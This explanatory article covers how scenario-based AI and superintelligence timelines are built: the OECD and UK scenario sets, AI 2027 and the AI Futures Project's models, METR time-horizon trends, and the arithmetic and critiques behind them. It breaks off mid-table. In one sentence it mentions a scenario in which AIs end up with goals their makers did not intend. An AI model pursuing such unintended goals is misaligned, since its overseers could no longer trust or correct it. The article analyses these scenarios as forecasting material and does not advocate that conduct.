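# Scenario-based timelines for AI and superintelligence: how they are built and why they remain speculative

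## What a scenario timeline is and where the method came from

A scenario-based timeline is a dated description of how artificial intelligence (AI) could develop over the coming years. Some timelines extend to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Governments, international bodies and small research groups publish them. Some timelines describe several possible futures in a few pages each, while others are long stories told month by month.

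People often confuse scenarios with forecasts. A scenario is a coherent description of how events could unfold, and its author need not think it likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, that people can later score against what happened.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible futures without attaching a probability to any of them. It is a working paper of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In one scenario, "Progress Continues", the AI systems of 2030 can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month, though they still learn poorly on the job. Hobbs and colleagues claimed only that this scenario was plausible, so it would not be proved wrong if AI in 2030 could manage only a day's work unaided.

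A forecast, by comparison, can be scored against what happens. The AI Futures Project is a small research group that publishes dated predictions about AI. In 2026, one of its three forecasters gave a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. A common scoring method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the milestone arrives by January 2030, the 60% forecast scores 0.16 and a sceptic's 20% scores 0.64; if it does not, the scores are 0.36 and 0.04. The forecast applies only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so it would be void if a government slowed the companies down.

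*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) collects complaints from scholars, going back to 1991, that "scenario" causes more confusion than almost any other term in the study of the future. Hughes reviewed the competing classifications and found wide agreement that a scenario describes a succession of events through time. A description of the world in 2030 that doesn't explain how it came about would not meet this definition.

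### Milestones, modes and medians

Most AI timelines forecast one of two milestones, and writers define each of them differently. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI about as capable as humans across cognitive tasks. Hobbs and colleagues note that several leading developers use the term for systems that match or exceed humans at most economically valuable work. Hobbs and colleagues themselves define it as AI that reaches human level on all nine of the OECD's capability indicators, including physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that met that standard but could not steer a robot around a kitchen would be AGI for the AI Futures Project but not for Hobbs and colleagues. Two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" may therefore be predicting quite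 different things.

Superintelligence is further off. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways AI could reach it. AI could do what people already do, but faster, on a larger scale or more accurately, or it could perform intellectual tasks that people cannot perform at all.

Then there is the date itself. A forecaster who is unsure spreads probability over many years, and two summaries of that spread turn up again and again. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date with even odds of arrival before or after it. They can lie years apart, as in this invented distribution for the arrival of AGI:

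| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14% | 14% |
| 2028 | 12% | 26% |
| 2029 | 10% | 36% |
| 2030 | 8% | 44% |
| 2031 | 6% | 50% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% (under 5% in any one year) | 75% |
| Later, or never | 25% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2031. Someone with this forecast can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI while thinking there is an 86% chance that it will not arrive that year. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long right tail, since AGI might take decades but cannot arrive in the past.

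The difference between a mode and a median has caused confusion. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), superintelligence arrives at the end of the title year, which was a mode. In the notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) put the authors' medians for AGI between 2028 and 2035. Nine months later, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the old mode with the output of a newer model run with median settings, and reported a delay. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Part of the shift was real, since lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. But if a forecaster quoted the mode from the table above one year and the median the next, the forecast would seem to have moved more than four years later even though it hadn't changed. Forecasts can also move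 earlier. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had soon moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Three types of scenario timeline

A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios that one body publishes together, usually without probabilities. Examples are the OECD's four scenarios and the five in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers. People who publish a set claim that its scenarios are plausible and cover a useful range, so they are wrong if events fall outside that range or if one of the scenarios could never have happened. In practice a set is hard to prove wrong, because honest caveats leave very little that could count as a miss. Hobbs and colleagues say their four scenarios are not exhaustive, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to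 contain elements of each of its five and perhaps to pass from one into another.

Readers still supply their own probabilities when scenarios come without them. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) records that Pierre Wack, who ran scenario work at the oil company Shell, found that managers who saw three scenarios along a single dimension took the middle one as the most likely. The British set sorts its five futures under three speeds of progress: slowed, continued and taken off. A busy official will probably plan for continued progress, because it is the middle option.

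A single-path scenario is one detailed, dated story that its authors think is about as likely as any other equally detailed one. They claim that its broad course is right or nearly so, and they are wrong if large features such as the order of events or the rough date turn out otherwise. *AI 2027* is a single-path scenario, although it forks into two endings. Its co-author Eli Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On big questions, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AIs would end up with goals their makers did not intend, the team tried to write down what they thought most likely. For particulars, they picked something specific even though it was unlikely to be exactly right. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the exact goals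 that the story's AIs acquire.

This trade-off follows from arithmetic. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Choosing the most likely event at every step does not solve the problem. In Lifland's example, something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A story that always follows the most likely outcome would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland suspected that *AI 2027* contained too few wild events, but he understood why the team had held back, since critics could have called each one absurd.

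A normative scenario is a story about what its authors think should happen. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* claims that people could carry out this plan and that it would turn out well. It is wrong if either claim is false, but not merely because governments ignore the advice. It also includes an ordinary forecast that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action.

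### From RAND to Shell

The usual account of the method's origins, repeated in SRI's *Scenario planning*, starts with Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, the American defence research institute. In his book *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn worked through a series of hypothetical nuclear wars, estimating the number of dead and describing how survivors would live and rebuild, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. SRI, also a research institute, later turned the technique into a formal procedure for companies and governments.

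Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined a scenario as an attempt to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". He gave several reasons for writing one. Planners tend to assume the future will resemble the present, even when they know better, and a vivid story counters that habit. A story also forces analysts to deal with details they could skip in an abstract argument. Kahn observed that analysts examine no details because no particular set seems worth the trouble, though they would learn a good deal from working through even a few arbitrary cases. A scenario also shows where someone's decision could change the course of events. Where history offers few real cases, invented ones can partly substitute for them.

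Critics told Kahn that scenarios could drift far enough from reality to mislead people. He replied that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device", that nobody can be sure what is unrealistic about a future nobody has seen, and that critics should object to particular scenarios rather than to the method. He had a point, since history does produce sequences of events that no sensible person would have believed in advance. But if a scenario that comes true counts in the method's favor, and one that doesn't was never a prediction, then no course of events can count against the method. It could still be judged by whether people who work with scenarios make better decisions than people who don't, but Kahn offered no measurement of that.

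Shell brought the method into business. In 1965 it set up a long-term planning activity that drew on Kahn's work, according to *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023). Wack came in to win the attention of Shell's most senior executives, and he and his colleague Ted Newland shaped the company's practice. Harvard Business Review (2013) describes Wack's role as telling plausible stories about how the world around Shell might change. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) explained that the company wanted these stories because forecasts had become less reliable. They had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but since the early 1970s their errors had grown more frequent and sometimes enormous. A company most needs a forecast when a major change is coming, but a forecast that assumes tomorrow will resemble today will miss that change.

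Shell's reputation for scenario planning rests on the oil crisis of 1973. Wack claimed only that the scenarios had prepared managers for the possibility of a crisis, not for its timing. The method's most celebrated success therefore offers no support for using scenarios to predict the year in which something will happen.

Practitioners now often sort futures into possible, plausible, probable and preferred, and the Government Office for Science uses these four terms to explain its own scenarios. In common usage, a possible future is any that could happen, a plausible one could happen given how people currently understand the world, a probable one is likely on present trends, and a preferred one is what somebody wants. A scenario set describes plausible futures, and a normative scenario describes a preferred one. A single-path scenario is harder to classify because its main plot is meant to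 be probable while its details are only meant to be plausible, and a reader cannot always tell which standard applies to a given sentence.

### Why AI attracts the method

Kahn's reason about missing cases applies fully to AI. A forecaster normally starts from a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past events. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, points out that no similar past events exist for the largest AI questions, such as whether humanity will come safely through the arrival of AI that transforms the world. The group also cites a poor record on smaller questions. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, though they did better in another analysis of different AI questions. The AI Futures Project calls its own task impossible. It compares the task to predicting the course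 of a third world war, except that superhuman AI would be an even larger departure from past events.

Disagreement over how to define "AGI" is another reason to use scenarios. A scenario can avoid the term and describe what systems do and how much supervision they need, as Hobbs and colleagues do in their main scenarios. Readers who disagree about whether a machine has general intelligence can still agree on what it would mean for an office if software did a month's work unattended.

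Governments have to make policy before the evidence settles. The Government Office for Science argues that AI presents deep uncertainty, in which even the range of outcomes is unknown, and that collecting data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve it. It concludes that officials should test each policy against several futures and prefer those that hold up. The claim about data goes too far. The office replaced its 2023 scenarios because AI had advanced so much in three years, so data evidently does bear on the question. The advice to officials works only when some policy does well in every future, which Convergence Analysis thinks will be rare. More often, a strategy succeeds in some scenarios and fails in others, so the person choosing has to judge which scenarios are likelier. That judgment depends on probabilities, whether or not anyone writes them down, which is why Convergence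 Analysis recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasting and not as a replacement.

Any such judgement depends on the quality of what went into the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues combined published research, expert interviews, professional foresight techniques and the extrapolation of past trends. The AI Futures Project lists trend extrapolation, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-plays in which participants act for companies, governments or AIs as a situation unfolds. Across the field, the main ingredients are measured trends, mathematical models that turn trends into dates, expert opinion, workshops and role-play. The mix changes along the timeline. Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* relies heavily on extrapolating straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, it has to estimate how much AI will speed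 up AI research, which it describes as much less predictable. By late 2027 in the story, it guesses at the strategy of machines more capable than the best humans in most fields, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

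## Projecting measured trends forward

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs to do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in *Against the METR graph*, a Transformer article that criticizes the measure. The OECD and the British government both draw on it for their scenarios.

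### From task times to a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Each AI system then tries the same tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to task length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

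The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, so its formula is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and, according to the OECD paper, an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Those two points put b at about 0.83. The same curve then gives GPT-5 a 90% chance at a ten-minute task and a 26% chance at an eight-hour one.

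The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page the group keeps up to date, explains that AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance at every two-hour task.

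The people METR times are new to each task. An employee who already knew the project would be quicker, so a two-hour horizon represents work that would take that employee less than two hours. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that AIs did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

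### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's first data, which ran from 2019 to early 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted those points much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which climbs to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve that levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and tiny changes in the data would have greatly changed the estimated ceiling. That was sensible, but it means METR could not have used the data to predict a coming plateau.

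The doubling time has since shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, reports that the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or about one every three months.

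Anyone who extends the trend has to choose one of these rates. Going from 12 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.8 doublings. Starting in February 2026, the trend would reach that length in early 2028 at the 196-day rate, in June 2027 at the 131-day rate and in January 2027 at the 89-day rate.

Even people who know the data well have underestimated progress. In mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes extending the long-run trend to just under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raising the guess to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Cotra put the chance of exceeding about 40 hours at only one in five. Within weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

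METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from the news site The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so models had reached the top of Cotra's range with six weeks of the year left.

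### How large the errors are

A single horizon measurement can be badly wrong. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra advised against taking the central figure literally. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than two years of progress at seven months per doubling. The uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had just reached that limit.

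Changes to the tasks or the analysis also affect the estimates. The January revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error multiplies every horizon by the same amount, so it shifts the trend line without changing its slope. With a doubling time of seven months,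 it would still move a projected date by about eight months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the slope.

METR fits its curve by assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up after 2023 may be an artifact of the time scale. This cannot explain growth since then, which took place above 30 minutes.

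### The OECD's four branches

The OECD paper turns the trend into dates in its final annex. Hobbs and colleagues took the software horizon of 2025 and a doubling time of seven months, and gave each of their four scenarios a different rule for what happens next:

- In "Progress Stalls", the horizon doubles once more and stops.
- In "Progress Slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
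- In "Progress Continues", the doubling time stays at seven months.
- In "Progress Accelerates", each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The annex's text gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes, but a table two pages later gives 137 minutes for software engineering. METR's figure is 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so 217 looks like a misreading of "2:17".

The annex stops all projections at 43,830 minutes, which it describes as roughly one month, on the assumption that time horizon is no longer a useful measure beyond that. This is a calendar month, including nights and weekends. Someone working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to work that long. If software horizons keep doubling every seven months, they reach a working month in March 2029 and the OECD's calendar month in June 2030.

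Hobbs and colleagues ran the same exercise for seven kinds of task. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how long each kind would take to reach 43,830 minutes if its doubling time stayed constant.

| Type of task | 50% horizon (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | Years to reach one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 119 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
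| Software engineering | 137 | 7 | 4.9 |
| Computer use | 1.8 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Web navigation | 2.5 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 | 6 | 7.3 |
| Autonomous driving | 93 | 20 | 14.8 |

The answers range from about one year to fifteen years. Basing a timeline on the software row alone means assuming that software is the skill that matters. That assumption could be right if AI that writes software goes on to speed up AI research, but the trend line itself is not evidence for it.

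### Why a shrinking doubling time reaches infinity

The accelerating branch has a mathematical property that is easy to miss. Suppose the first doubling takes d months and each later one is shorter by a fraction r. The total time for n doublings is

T = d + d(1 − r) + d(1 − r)² + … + d(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by (1 − r) and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except the first and the last. That leaves rT = d − d(1 − r)ⁿ, and so

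T = d(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r

As n grows, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and T approaches d/r, so infinitely many doublings fit within that time. Any r above zero therefore implies that AI will complete infinitely long tasks by a particular month. With d at seven months and a start in August 2025, a 10% shrinkage gives June 2031 and a 3% shrinkage gives January 2045. A forecaster who assumes that each doubling will be shorter than the last by a fixed percentage has already assumed this outcome, and the choice of percentage affects only its date.

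Hobbs and colleagues place "Progress Accelerates", in which AI matches or exceeds people at cognitive tasks, at about 2030. They call their 10% "relatively arbitrary" and report that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration at all. The annex gives no task length for the scenario, but it is possible to work backwards. In this reconstruction, which is not the OECD's own calculation, 20 doublings from August 2025 reproduce all four dates:

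| Each doubling is shorter by | Date of the 20th doubling | Date of infinite task length | OECD's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | July 2027 | July 2027 | 2027 |
| 10% | September 2030 | June 2031 | about 2030 |
| 3% | June 2034 | January 2045 | 2034 |
| 0% | April 2037 | never | 2037 |

Twenty-one doublings also fit the dates, but 19 would move the last date forward to 2036 and 22 would push it into 2038. Starting from 137 minutes, 20 doublings lead to a task that would take one person about 1,200 years of full-time work. In the 30% row, the twentieth doubling takes around six hours. The OECD did not propose either figure as a description of real AI, and both lie far beyond the annex's cut-off of one month, but the dates depend on continuing the calculation that far.

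### Checking the branches against 2026

The branches are hard to tell apart at first. The three that keep growing all begin with a seven-month doubling, so they rise from 137 minutes in August 2025 to about four hours by February 2026. The stalled branch levels off at 4.6 hours. METR's estimate for February 2026 was 12 hours.

That comparison is not quite fair, because METR had changed its tasks in between. GPT-5 scored 214 minutes on the new set, and doubling every seven months from there gives 6.5 hours by February. This is within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, so the February result alone did not refute that rate.

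The November result is harder to reconcile with the scenarios. Starting from 137 minutes, the horizon reaches a 40-hour working week in September 2027 on the accelerating branch, in January 2028 on the steady one and in the middle of 2029 on the slow one. Even starting from 214 minutes, the accelerating branch reaches it no earlier than about May 2027. GPT-6 Astra had reached it by November 2026. METR had changed its tasks again by then, and the new figure surely has a wide margin of error too, but the gap is at least six months even on the OECD's fastest branch. On software tasks, the scenarios that Hobbs and colleagues published in February 2026 were therefore too slow at every point within their first year. Most of the error came from the starting rate. They used a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019, but by the time they stopped collecting evidence in October 2025 the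 recent doubling time was already nearer four and a half months.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Developers have achieved this progress by using far more compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI. The amount used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, according to the OECD paper. Chips deliver only about 30% more performance per dollar each year, so the cost of training rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply the cost by about 170.

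The estimates Hobbs and colleagues rely on suggest that this growth can last until about 2030. By then, a single training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4. It would draw roughly 6 gigawatts of power, compared with about 20 gigawatts for all US data centres, and would probably have to be spread over several sites. Electricity is likely to be the first limit, followed closely by chip production and data. The amount of text added to the web each year is growing more slowly than the amount developers train on, but they can also use video, audio and synthetic data (examples generated by AI). Synthetic data works best where answers are easy to check.

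These limits affect the slower branches most. The steady branch does not complete its 20 doublings until 2037, seven years after power is expected to run short, and according to the annex, AI may not keep up the same pace beyond 2030. The accelerating branch finishes just as the limits begin to take effect. If progress depends on compute, long timelines should therefore be longer than a straight-line projection suggests, while short ones may be unaffected.

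It is uncertain how much progress depends on compute. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Developers might keep finding such improvements after compute stops growing, but some analysts think the most valuable ones help only in very large models. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the link between scale and performance is a pattern in past data, not a law. They also expected a much earlier slowdown in the growth of compute used to train models to reason. That compute had been growing tenfold a year, but around 2026 it would approach the total available for training, and its growth would slow to fourfold a year.

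A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no obvious sign of that slowdown. One possible reason is that AI now does part of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the gain to AI's own work.

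### From test tasks to AGI

The fastest gains have come where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other kinds of work may not have seen the same speedup. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but they have no such supply of problems for teaching it to choose a research direction.

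METR added tasks of that second kind in November. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

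Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the size of this gap. At an 80% success rate, extrapolated METR horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a different index of AI ability, and the companies may not count success in the same way. Still, OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. If the factor stayed at 33, performance on real work would lag test results by about five doublings, which is three years at the seven-month rate or 18 months at the current one. But Naam also found that the gap grew between June and October 2026. If it keeps growing, forecasters can't predict when AI will be able to do real work by adding a fixed delay to test results.

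The time horizon is good evidence of how quickly AI has recently improved at tasks a computer can check, and it would be foolish to ignore that improvement when planning. To predict a date for AGI from it, a forecaster must also decide what length of task counts as AGI, which can't be determined from METR's data. If the time horizon starts at GPT-5's 137 minutes and keeps doubling every seven months, it reaches a working month in March 2029, a working year in spring 2031, and, in April 2037, the 1,200 years implied by the OECD's dates.

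## Models that turn trends into dates

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to choose a milestone and decide how much AI will speed up its own development before reaching it. A timelines model makes both choices explicit. The forecaster sets a range of values for each uncertain quantity, and a computer draws one value from each range, simulates the future that follows, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by a given year is taken as the probability of reaching it by then. The best-known models of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, which gave five rounds of dates between April 2025 and November 2026.

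### The model published with AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published the first model as one of the research supplements to *AI 2027*. The model used two methods to predict the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder.

One method extrapolated METR's time horizon to the estimated length a superhuman coder would need, by counting the doublings required and calculating how long they would take. In some runs the doubling time stayed constant, and in others each doubling took less time than the one before. In the model, progress also sped up as AI took over part of the research.

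The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", started from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The method fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores to predict when AI would reach the top of the scale. It then added time for each difference between the test and a programmer's real job, such as having to work in a very large body of code.

The model's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

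### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, mainly of its accelerating curve. Because such a curve reaches infinity by a fixed date, the starting point hardly matters. Suppose the first doubling takes five months, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years. An AI that starts with a 15-minute horizon gets there in 41 months, and one that starts with a one-second horizon takes only six months longer. With a constant five-month doubling time, starting at one second instead of 15 minutes would add more than four years.

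One of the model's authors at first disputed the criticism that the starting horizon made almost no difference, citing medians that ranged from 2027 to 2035. He later accepted that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low.

The authors also made smaller concessions. titotal objected that they had to guess the highest possible RE-Bench score before they could fit a curve to it. They agreed, but replied that a fit with a guessed ceiling was better than no fit. They accepted, however, that their RE-Bench forecast was inconsistent with the time-horizon trend, and that they should perhaps drop RE-Bench altogether. They also dropped an argument for the accelerating curve based on the difference between companies' internal and public models, and apologised for posting a graph on social media that did not closely resemble a typical run of their model. Separately, they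 found an error in how the model filled in AI's growing contribution to research. After they fixed it, the curve matched past data much better.

This left the main dispute unsettled. The doubling time has since fallen from about seven months to under four, so some acceleration was real. But a couple of years of shortening is weak evidence that the doubling time will keep shrinking by a fixed percentage until it reaches zero. Naam also found that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* forecast, at 80% success, were 111 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its internal work. Part of that gap comes from the difference between test tasks and real ones, which a different curve would not remove.

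### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project replaced the first model with its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The group considered relying on expert opinion instead, but saw "nothing close to an expert consensus" and thought most experts had given the subject little attention.

In the new model, AI capability depends on effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as chips. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The model runs through three stages.

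In the first stage, AIs automate a rising share of coding tasks as effective compute grows, following an S-shaped curve. The curve's upper limit is above 100%, because a curve that only approached 100% would leave some important tasks to humans forever. Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, but experiments also need chips, so research speeds up less than coding does. The stage ends with the Automated Coder.

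Next, AI automates "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. Better taste yields more progress from the same number of experiments. Lifland's median estimate is that top researchers' taste is worth four times that of a median researcher. AIs move up through this range as effective compute grows. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

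After that, better AIs do more research, which produces better AIs. This loop leads to what the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, its version of AGI, and then to superintelligence. The loop's speed depends on whether AIs improve at research faster than new ideas become harder to find. If the next doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but the improved AIs do research 1.8 times as fast, the doubling takes 83% as long as the previous one. If the two numbers are swapped, it takes 120% as long. Progress accelerates in the first case even without more chips, and slows down in the second unless compute grows. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats which of these happens as the key question about an intelligence explosion, the runaway version of the loop.

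In the December version, developers benefited from a better algorithm immediately. In reality, they first have to train a new model with it, which takes time and chips. The group added this step in August 2026, and very fast jumps from automated research to superintelligence became less likely in the model.

### How the dates moved up to August 2026

In December 2025 the group changed its model, which made its median date for full coding automation three to five years later. Most of the shift came from a change in how the model treats AI's speedup of AI research, and less came from new data about AI. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029.

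The AI Futures Project reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast had moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. METR had revised its tasks, and newly tested systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year. He did this because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because a measurement required it. Dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by more than six months if each doubling takes four months.

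In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their dates as only slightly earlier than before. Brendan Halstead was giving a forecast for the first time. Their forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
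| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same model. They nearly agreed on how soon the milestone could arrive, but the latest dates they took seriously were 40 years apart, so the model did not produce a single prediction.

The August update also admitted two "huge weaknesses" in relying on the time horizon. It was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also strongly disagreed about how much the trend would accelerate, which could produce vastly different dates. The second weakness is close to titotal's complaint 14 months earlier. In response, the authors added two more ways to locate the threshold for an Automated Coder, coding uplift and revenue.

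### Working through the uplift method

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this contribution doubles at regular intervals. If U₀ is today's uplift, U* the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and D the doubling time, the wait is

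t = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table varies his inputs within the range of the evidence he considered:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Target uplift | Wait | Arrival |
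|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |

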